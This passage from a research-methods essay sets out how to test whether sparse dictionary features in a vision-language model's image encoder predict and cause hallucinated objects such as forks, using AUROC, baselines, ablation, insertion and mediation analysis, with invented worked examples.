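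s(i, o) = max over patches p of z_k(x_p), where k is the feature chosen for o

The maximum suits a fork that seems to appear on only one or two patches. For each object, the AUROC compares a picture i with a false alarm and a picture j with a correct rejection:

AUROC_o = P(s(i, o) > s(j, o)) + ½ P(s(i, o) = s(j, o))

Comparing pictures for the same object matters because dog features may have larger activations than fork features, and the model may also report absent dogs more often than absent forks. The results can then be averaged across objects, with more weight for objects that have more pairs to compare.

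The second term matters because sparse features are usually zero. Suppose a fork feature is active on 30% of the false alarms and 10% of the correct rejections. If its activation strength adds no further information, the AUROC is only 0.60, although the feature is three times as common among false alarms. A study should therefore report these percentages along with the AUROC.

### What the feature has to beat

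A good score is informative only if simpler predictors do worse. Four comparisons would be useful:

| Predictor of a false fork | What it would mean if it did as well as the fork feature |
|---|---|
| Co-occurrence: how often forks appear with the other objects in the picture | The feature may only indicate the type of scene |
| CLIP's similarity between the picture and "a photo of a fork" | The dictionary adds nothing to CLIP's own score |
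| A linear probe trained to detect forks in the patch vectors | The encoder has a signal, but finding it doesn't require a dictionary |
| Another object's feature, such as the toaster's | The picture is difficult in general |

Co-occurrence is the most important confounder. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) reports that a model's scores for absent objects vary a lot with how often those objects appear alongside the ones in the image. POPE's adversarial questions deliberately use absent objects that often appear with those in the image, so mixing them with questions about randomly chosen objects would make any feature for a common scene look predictive. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) introduces HalluScope, a benchmark with separate questions about absent objects that are unrelated to the scene and those that usually belong in it.

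CLIP's similarity score may also be a competing predictor. Ren and colleagues tested it only on questions that LLaVA got wrong, where it was mostly right, so their result doesn't show whether the score separates false alarms from correct rejections. Linear probes may be a stronger predictor. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, probes on a multimodal model's hidden states identified which objects were present with over 95% accuracy. This accuracy doesn't guarantee that probes predict false alarms, because a probe could be right about nearly every picture the model gets wrong.

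A logistic regression can combine the predictors:

log-odds of "yes" = a_o + b₁ × co-occurrence + b₂ × similarity + b₃ × feature

Here a_o accounts for the model reporting some objects more readily than others. Researchers would fit this model with and without the last term and compare the AUROCs on new pictures. All questions about a picture have to stay in the same fold, for both the fitted baselines and the combined model. The probe should be compared separately because it may detect the same false sign of a fork as the fork feature. In that case the feature may add nothing to the probe, even though the encoder contains the error.

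### A feature that only looks predictive

An invented example shows why co-occurrence matters. A model answers questions about forks in 400 pictures that contain none, 200 of laid tables and 200 of other scenes.

| Scene | Fork feature | Pictures | False alarms | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laid table | active | 160 | 80 | 50% |
| Laid table | zero | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Other | active | 20 | 1 | 5% |
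| Other | zero | 180 | 9 | 5% |
| All | active | 180 | 81 | 45% |
| All | zero | 220 | 29 | 13% |

Over all 400 pictures, false alarms are more than three times as common when the feature is active, and the feature predicts them with an AUROC of 0.70. But within both laid tables and other scenes, the false alarm rate is the same whether or not the feature is active, so the AUROC in each group is 0.50. The feature is predictive overall only because it is usually active on laid tables, where the model often reports forks. Knowing whether the picture shows a laid table is enough on its own to give an AUROC of 0.78.

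Suppose instead that, among the laid tables, the model reported a fork in 90 of the 160 pictures where the feature was active and 10 of the 40 where it wasn't. The number of false alarms would be the same, but the rates would be 56% and 25%, and the AUROC within laid tables would be 0.60. The feature would add predictive information beyond the scene. It might still be responding to crowded tables or shiny objects, so researchers would need to match the pictures on more than the scene.

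### Enough errors, and real ones

POPE is probably too small for this test. Qwen2.5-VL produces roughly 75 false alarms on the adversarial subset, an average of less than one for each of COCO's 80 kinds of object. Researchers could collect more from the same 500 pictures by asking about every absent object, which would give up to 38,500 questions. The existing annotations allow this because the annotators looked for all 80 kinds in each picture.

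A test of whether internal features predict hallucination would need a fixed rule for deciding what counts as a "yes". *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) distinguishes four ways of reading a yes/no answer from a model, such as searching the generated text for either word. Always taking the model's most likely answer would keep random sampling from turning correct rejections into false alarms.

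Label errors matter more here than in an ordinary accuracy test. Neuhaus and Hein found that 2.2% of the adversarial "no" labels were wrong, which is about 33 of 1,500 questions. If Qwen correctly answered "yes" to most of these, they could make up over a third of its 75 apparent false alarms. A good fork feature would be active in pictures where the labels missed a fork, so it would seem to predict hallucination very well. To prevent this, people would have to check every picture where the model answers "yes" and the label is "no".

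## Causal tests that would support a link

A fork feature could predict better than any baseline when a model will report a fork that isn't there, yet play no part in causing the error. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the feature and observe the answer. They also have to state their claim narrowly, because showing that the encoder's activity as a whole matters is too easy. The language model receives a picture only as patch vectors, so if researchers replace all 576 patch vectors of one picture with those of another and keep the question the same, LLaVA answers exactly as it would for the second picture. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, call such a set of vectors a cut, because the output depends on the input only through it.

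Some encoder activity contributes causally to every answer, even when a language prior that links forks with plates leads the model to report a fork that isn't in the image. Removing the information about plates from the patch vectors could stop the model from reporting the fork, even though the encoder made no mistake.

Causal experiments should test whether the absent object's own feature causes the hallucination. If it does, the model would report a fork because the encoder's fork feature is active on an image of a table without one. Alternatively, the encoder may represent the surroundings accurately, and the language model may infer the fork from them. Damaging the encoder's output would change the answer in either case, so researchers need edits that affect one mechanism without affecting the other.

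### Ablation on natural false alarms

If the fork feature causes the false report, removing it should make that report less likely. Researchers would collect pictures for which the unedited model falsely reports a fork, and have people confirm that there is none. They would then set the feature to zero on every patch, add back the reconstruction error and ask the model the same question again. Lyu and colleagues zeroed groups of features across a whole benchmark and set single features to −10 in a few pictures, but they did not run this test.

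Suppose the model reports a nonexistent fork in 300 pictures, and the feature is active in 200 of them. Ablating the feature can't change the other 100 answers, because there is nothing to subtract. If ablation corrects 120 of the 200, the feature was necessary for 60% of the false reports where it was active, but for only 40% of all false reports. A study that reported only the 60% would overstate how much of the hallucination the feature explains.

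The control is to ablate a different feature that is active on the same patches and contributes a vector of the same length. If ablating the fork feature reverses no more false reports of forks than this control does, the result is evidence against the link.

Reversals are a coarse measure, so researchers should also record the log-odds of "yes", which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of "yes" to the chance of "no". Suppose two fork features each add 2 to the log-odds and everything else adds −1, for a total of 3. Ablating one feature lowers the total to 1. The answer stays "yes", but the drop of 2 shows that the feature contributed.

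Even the log-odds can miss a contribution. If the language model responds only to the stronger of two equal fork features, ablating either one changes nothing. Such overlap is common among larger parts of these models. Liu and colleagues, who traced hallucination to components of the language model, restored groups of components together and compared the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. Across five models, the joint effect was between 7% and 69% of the sum, and 32% on average. Researchers should therefore also ablate all the known fork features at once. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) note in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that some networks also have backup components that become active only when another part is missing. For both reasons, finding no effect from an ablation is weaker evidence than finding one.

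### Inserting the feature where the model says "no"

The reverse test starts with pictures that contain no fork, where the model correctly reports none and the fork feature is zero. Researchers add the feature at a strength that occurs naturally and check whether the model now reports a fork. One simple way to set the strength is to copy the feature's activations, patch by patch, from a false alarm with a similar layout. Editing all 576 patches would create a pattern unlike anything the encoder produces. Gu and colleagues edited the smallest set of patches that held at least 80% of the feature's total activation, with a minimum of four patches, and the same rule would suit this test.

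Inserting the feature may change few answers, even if the feature contributes to natural errors. Suppose the log-odds of "yes" average −1.5 on the correct rejections and 1.0 on the false alarms, and inserting the feature adds 0.5. Only pictures already close to the threshold will switch to "yes", but the increase is still a fifth of the gap between the two groups, and that fraction is a useful estimate of the feature's contribution.

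For the control, researchers insert a toaster feature on the same patches at the same strength. This should make the model more likely to answer "yes" when asked about a toaster, but not when asked about a fork. If it causes as many false reports of forks as the fork feature does, the edit merely disturbs the vectors. The link also loses support if the fork feature has no more effect on answers about forks than the toaster feature at any strength within the natural range.

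The effect of an inserted feature may also depend on the scene. If inserting a fork feature makes the model report nonexistent forks on laid tables but not on office desks, the encoder's error and the language prior would be joint causes, and a test on desks alone would miss the encoder's part.

### Specificity

An edit that makes the model answer "no" more often will remove false reports of forks whatever their cause, so researchers also have to test the edit on pictures that contain forks. Suppose ablation reverses 120 of 200 false alarms but also 100 of 200 correct detections. The edit then mostly makes the model answer "no", because the two rates, 60% and 50%, differ by only 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10 points even if all the answers are independent. If the edit reversed 120 false alarms and only 10 correct detections, the difference would be 55 points and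 the edit would be specific to false alarms.

Lost detections can have an innocent explanation, though. If the model uses the fork feature to recognise real forks, removing the feature should cost it some of them. Questions about other objects help to tell a general push towards "no" from a loss of evidence about forks. Questions about absent knives are especially useful, since a laid table suggests knives as strongly as forks. These invented counts are each out of 200:

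| Edit | False forks removed | Real forks lost | Real plates lost | False knives removed | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 100 | 90 | 115 | general push towards "no" |
| B | 120 | 100 | 6 | 10 | loss of fork evidence, true and false |
| C | 120 | 10 | 6 | 10 | loss of mostly false fork evidence |
| D | 120 | 10 | 6 | 110 | loss of evidence for a laid table |

Edit C supports the link most strongly. Its result could occur if a real fork activates several features strongly while a false one depends on a single weak feature. Edit B is compatible with the link but would make a poor repair. Edit D counts against the link because it removes false knives almost as often as false forks. The supposed fork feature probably represents a laid table, and the model infers both forks and knives from that.

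Models are usually less confident in false answers than in true ones, so even a general push towards "no" reverses more false alarms than correct detections. For a fair comparison, researchers can raise the threshold for "yes" until the model loses as many real forks as it does with the edit, as Zhou did for hazard warnings. If the edit removes 120 of 200 false forks and loses 10 real ones, and a threshold that also loses 10 real forks removes 45 false ones, the edit's advantage is 75 false forks rather than 120.

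Kravets and colleagues found that removing an object's feature can introduce other false details, so researchers should also have the model describe each picture again and count every false object.

### Matched controls

Each of these tests should include, as controls, an edit of the same size to another active feature and a run through the dictionary with no edit. Once researchers add the reconstruction error back, the unedited run must reproduce the original answers exactly.

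The third control uses a dense direction. Researchers train a linear probe to recognise forks in the patch vectors and subtract a vector of the same length along the probe's direction. If this removes as many false forks and is equally specific, the encoder contains false evidence of a fork, but finding it doesn't require a sparse dictionary. If the dense edit works and the sparse one fails, the dictionary has probably missed the evidence or split it among many features.

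The probe must learn from labels of whether a fork is present, not from the model's answers. A direction trained to turn "yes" into "no" would do so very well whether or not the encoder's false activity lies along it. Tanyel and Ayvaz report a similar problem with distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction to change a model's output. On a benchmark of grammatical tasks for language models, its effect was typically two to three times that of swapping the entire vector. They show that part of a vector can have more effect than the whole only when the remaining parts push the output the other way, and that training for a large effect selects such parts.

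"Matched in size" can mean several things. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice matters in Gemma and Llama language models. They copied a fixed group of dictionary features from one sentence to another, for instance to change the preferred next word from "is" to "are". They made each edit twice, first with activations from the dictionary's own encoder and then with activations that another method calculated for the same features. They rescaled the second edit to match the first before comparing them.

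On 304 new inputs for Llama, the original edit made the model rank the other sentence's word higher in 175 cases. When the researchers matched the total length of the edits, the second edit failed to do this in 11 of those cases and did it in one additional case. When they instead matched how far each edit shifted the probabilities of all possible next words, the second edit gave the same result as the original on every input. But on 24 inputs about grammatical gender, matching length separately at each word gave the closest agreement. No matching rule was best throughout, so researchers should state what they held equal and try more than one rule.

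Yes/no questions create a further difficulty. Zhang and colleagues measured the shift in probabilities with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If almost all of the probability is on "yes" and "no", matching a second edit to the first on this divergence leaves only about two possible results. For example, if one edit lowers the chance of "yes" from 70% to 40%, any other edit with the same divergence must either lower it to 40% too or raise it to about 91%. Researchers could avoid this by measuring the shift on an unrelated question about the same picture, such as the colour of the tablecloth, since the edited vectors are the same for both questions.

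Some edits can't be matched within a reasonable range, and leaving them out makes the comparison look better than it should. In one gender test, Zhang and colleagues could match only 16 of 40 inputs. When they widened the range, the newly matched inputs generally showed larger disagreements than the original 16. A study should report how many cases it failed to match and the results for all attempts.

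### Other dictionaries and other models

Because ablations often have a different effect when the dictionary comes from another training run, researchers should repeat the tests with several. They first need the corresponding fork feature in each dictionary. Li found a cheap way to check a candidate. It compares what the two features add to the vectors at the edited layer:

layer error = squared difference between the two contributions ÷ squared size of the first contribution

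Li predicted that two ablations would have similar effects on the encoder's output whenever this error was at most 0.25. The prediction was wrong for only 23 to 34 of 2,560 pairs, depending on the encoder, the layer and the dictionary's size. One wrong prediction persisted on new images, so the check can narrow the candidates but can't replace the ablation.

If the ablation reverses about 120 of 200 hallucinated forks in each of five dictionaries, the result probably reflects the encoder. Counts of 120, 40, 25, 20 and 15 would suggest that the result depends on one dictionary's training run. A dictionary with no corresponding feature should stay in the results and count as a failure.

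The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 feed the same CLIP vectors into their projectors, so the fork feature has the same activation in both. If a fork appears only in the smaller model's output, the feature can't be the whole explanation, and the difference must arise in the projector or the language model. Repeating the result in a model with another encoder would require a new dictionary and would show that the mechanism isn't peculiar to CLIP.

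### Mediation with edited pictures

Ablation and insertion test whether the fork feature can affect the answer, but they don't measure how much of the scene's influence passes through it. Causal mediation analysis measures this by changing the scene and the feature separately.

In a hypothetical test, a model has a 0.70 chance of reporting a fork in a picture of a laid table that has none. When an image editor removes the plates, the chance falls to 0.30, so the plates had raised it by 0.40. They may have done so by falsely activating the fork feature or by some other route, such as accurate plate features from which the language model inferred a fork. To distinguish these routes, researchers run the edited picture again, but set the fork feature on each patch to its activation in the original picture. This raises the chance from 0.30 to 0.38.

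| Picture | Fork feature's activations | Chance of "fork" |
|---|---|---|
| With plates | its own | 0.70 |
| Without plates | its own | 0.30 |
| Without plates | copied from the picture with plates | 0.38 |
| With plates | copied from the picture without plates | 0.55 |

Write P(picture, activations) for the chance of "fork", with x₁ for the picture with plates, x₀ for the picture without them, and M(x) for the fork feature's activations on picture x. Then:

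total effect = P(x₁, M(x₁)) − P(x₀, M(x₀)) = 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40

indirect effect = P(x₀, M(x₁)) − P(x₀, M(x₀)) = 0.38 − 0.30 = 0.08

share through the feature = 0.08 ÷ 0.40 = 20%

Most of the other 0.32 may come from accurate plate features, but other false features could also contribute. Restoring only the plate features would help separate the two. The 20% is a share of the plates' effect, not of the whole hallucination, since the model still assigns a fork a probability of 0.30 without the plates.

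The last row of the table gives the reverse comparison. Removing the plates' influence on the fork feature from the original picture lowers the chance from 0.70 to 0.55, a drop of 0.15, or 37.5% of the total effect. The two figures differ because the feature has more influence when the plates are present. A study should report both figures, and preferably repeat the calculation in log-odds, since the same change in probability is harder to produce near 0 or 1 than near 0.5.

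Researchers should average each effect over many pairs of pictures before dividing one by the other. If they averaged the ratios instead, a pair in which removing the plates changes the chance by only 0.01 could give a share of several hundred percent and distort the average.

### What the calculation assumes

The 20% figure is reliable only if the plates are the only difference between the original and edited pictures. An image editor may leave smudges or remove a napkin along with a plate, so people have to check every pair. A second set of edits should remove an irrelevant object of similar size, such as a vase, to measure the effect of editing itself. The two pictures must also line up, so that patch 200 covers the same part of the table in both.

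The feature must also capture all of the false fork evidence. If some of it lies in a second fork feature or in the reconstruction error, the calculation assigns that part to the other routes and the share is too low. If the feature represents laid tables instead, the calculation may be correct, but the feature is mislabeled and the share is not evidence about false forks in the encoder.

Copying all the patch vectors from the picture with plates is a good check on the procedure. It must bring the chance back to exactly 0.70, because those vectors are all the language model receives of the picture. The shares for individual features, however, need not add up to 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that effects add up approximately when researchers split a vector into parts at right angles to one another, but they warn that this rule doesn't extend to dictionary directions, which overlap.

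A share above 100% is therefore possible but needs careful interpretation. In an earlier experiment, a single direction for sentiment scored 109.8% at a place in a language model where swapping everything gives exactly 100%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz re-ran the experiment, they got 114.7%, with a 95% interval from 85.0% to 137.4%. Because that interval includes 100%, the apparent excess could be due to chance.

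### Unnatural combinations of activations

The third run in the mediation table gives the language model vectors that the encoder might never produce. The fork feature has the strength it had beside a plate, while the rest of each vector encodes a bare tablecloth. The projector's response depends on the whole vector, so the feature may have a different effect in these vectors than in the original picture. If so, the 0.08 holds for the edited vectors but is a poor estimate of what happened in the natural error.

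Makelov and colleagues describe a more serious form of this problem in language models. Their method, activation patching, copies part of a vector from run A into run B. For a direction v of length 1, the new vector is

b′ = b + (p_A − p_B) v

where p_A and p_B are the amounts of v in the two original vectors. Suppose a vector has two numbers. The first is 2 with plates and 0 without them, but nothing later in the model uses it. The second is 0 in both pictures, and the model would report a fork if it ever exceeded 0.5. Now copy the diagonal direction, v = (1, 1)/√2, from the picture with plates to the other.

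| Vector | Values | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| With plates | (2, 0) | no |
| Without plates | (0, 0) | no |
| Without plates, whole vector copied | (2, 0) | no |
| Without plates, diagonal copied | (1, 1) | yes |

The edit along the diagonal direction changes the answer by activating a second number that neither picture uses. The direction is therefore not the route from plates to forks, even though it differs between the pictures. The same thing happened in a real language model. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that in Makelov and colleagues' test, editing one such direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while copying the whole component increased it by 8%.

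Sparse features are less exposed to this risk than directions trained to change an answer, because they are trained for reconstruction without regard to the answer. LLaVA's projector also maps each vector to a larger one, so it need not discard any direction completely, although it may respond only weakly to some. But choosing a feature because its edits work reintroduces the risk, since the search can find one that changes the answer through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

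Researchers can check a feature's effect by copying whole vectors. Suppose the fork feature was active on 12 patches of the original picture, and researchers copy the complete vectors from those patches into the picture without plates. If the chance of "fork" rises from 0.30 to only 0.31, while the feature alone raises it to 0.38, then those vectors don't naturally produce most of the feature's effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz found a clear case of this at the last word of a sentence, where a trained direction had 49% of the effect of replacing the sentence, but copying the whole vector had at most about 4%.

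This check can be too strict, because a small number of patches may affect the answer only together with others. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore also copy the vectors together with those from one other region, and use the larger of the two effects. Small edits still need the check, because even an edit no longer than the natural difference between two inputs can activate an unused pathway.

### Separate images and uncertainty

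Before the final measurement, researchers make choices such as which feature to edit, on which patches and how strongly. If they use the test images to make these choices, they will tend to pick settings that worked there partly by chance. They should use one set of images to find the feature, another to choose the edit, and a third to measure its effect. Li set a good example by fixing the main criteria in advance and then repeating the measurements on 500 new images.

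The questions used to find features and the questions used to test them must not share pictures. Liu and colleagues used separate POPE questions to find and test their components, but their description doesn't mention splitting by picture. If they drew the 1,000 discovery questions at random, those questions would cover about nine-tenths of POPE's 500 pictures. Sharing pictures would be a real problem when testing an encoder feature, because its activations don't depend on the question.

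Answers about the same picture also tend to be correlated, so margins of error that assume independent answers are too small. Suppose 200 false alarms come from 40 pictures, with five absent objects in each, and outcomes within a picture have a correlation of 0.3. The variance is then 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large as for independent answers, and the margin of error on a 60% reversal rate is about 10 percentage points instead of 7.

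Questions are also grouped by object, since all the questions about forks depend on the same fork feature. A result from 150 forks and 50 other objects is mainly about forks. One solution is to resample both pictures and objects, with replacement, a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results. The resampling must keep each edit with its control and both pictures of a mediation pair together. Zhang and colleagues similarly resampled groups of sentences that shared the same nouns.

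### Which results would point to which stage

A wrong answer looks the same wherever in the model it began. To distinguish three explanations for false hazard warnings, Zhou wrote down what each predicted before testing it on edited scenes. The same can be done for false forks, with one dictionary before the projector and another after it. In this table, an edit "works" if it is specific and removes more false forks than its matched control.

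| Ablating the encoder's fork feature | Ablating the fork feature after the projector | Further result | Place of error supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| works | works | the encoder feature carries most of the plates' effect | encoder |
| fails | works | the encoder feature is zero on the patches concerned | projector |
| fails | fails | restoring accurate plate features brings back most of the plates' effect | language model |
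| works for some false forks | works for some | the encoder feature carries a modest share, such as 20% | encoder and language model together |
| removes false forks and false knives alike | same | the feature is active on any laid table | language model, with a mislabelled feature |
| fails | fails | removing a dense fork direction from the encoder's output works | encoder, in a form that the dictionary missed |
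| works in one dictionary of five | varies | the other dictionaries have a fork feature, but ablating it fails | none yet |

The projector row needs the most caution because it is valid only if the encoder's dictionary missed nothing. A probe on the same patches before the projector should also find no sign of a fork. LLaVA's projector processes each patch separately, so a true projector error should recur whenever the projector receives the same patch vector, regardless of the rest of the image.

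The evidence for the language-model row would be weak if it came only from failed ablations. Suppose the fork ablation and its control each reverse 10 of 200 false alarms. If the answers are treated as independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 percentage points, so the fork feature could still be necessary for a few percent of the false alarms. Restoring the plate features gives positive evidence. If this alone raised the chance of "fork" from 0.30 to 0.62, accurate information about the plates would be enough to produce 80% of the plates' effect, provided that the restored features did not also activate a false fork feature in a later encoder layer. Editing the vectors that go straight to the projector rules out that possibility, because no encoder layers come after them.
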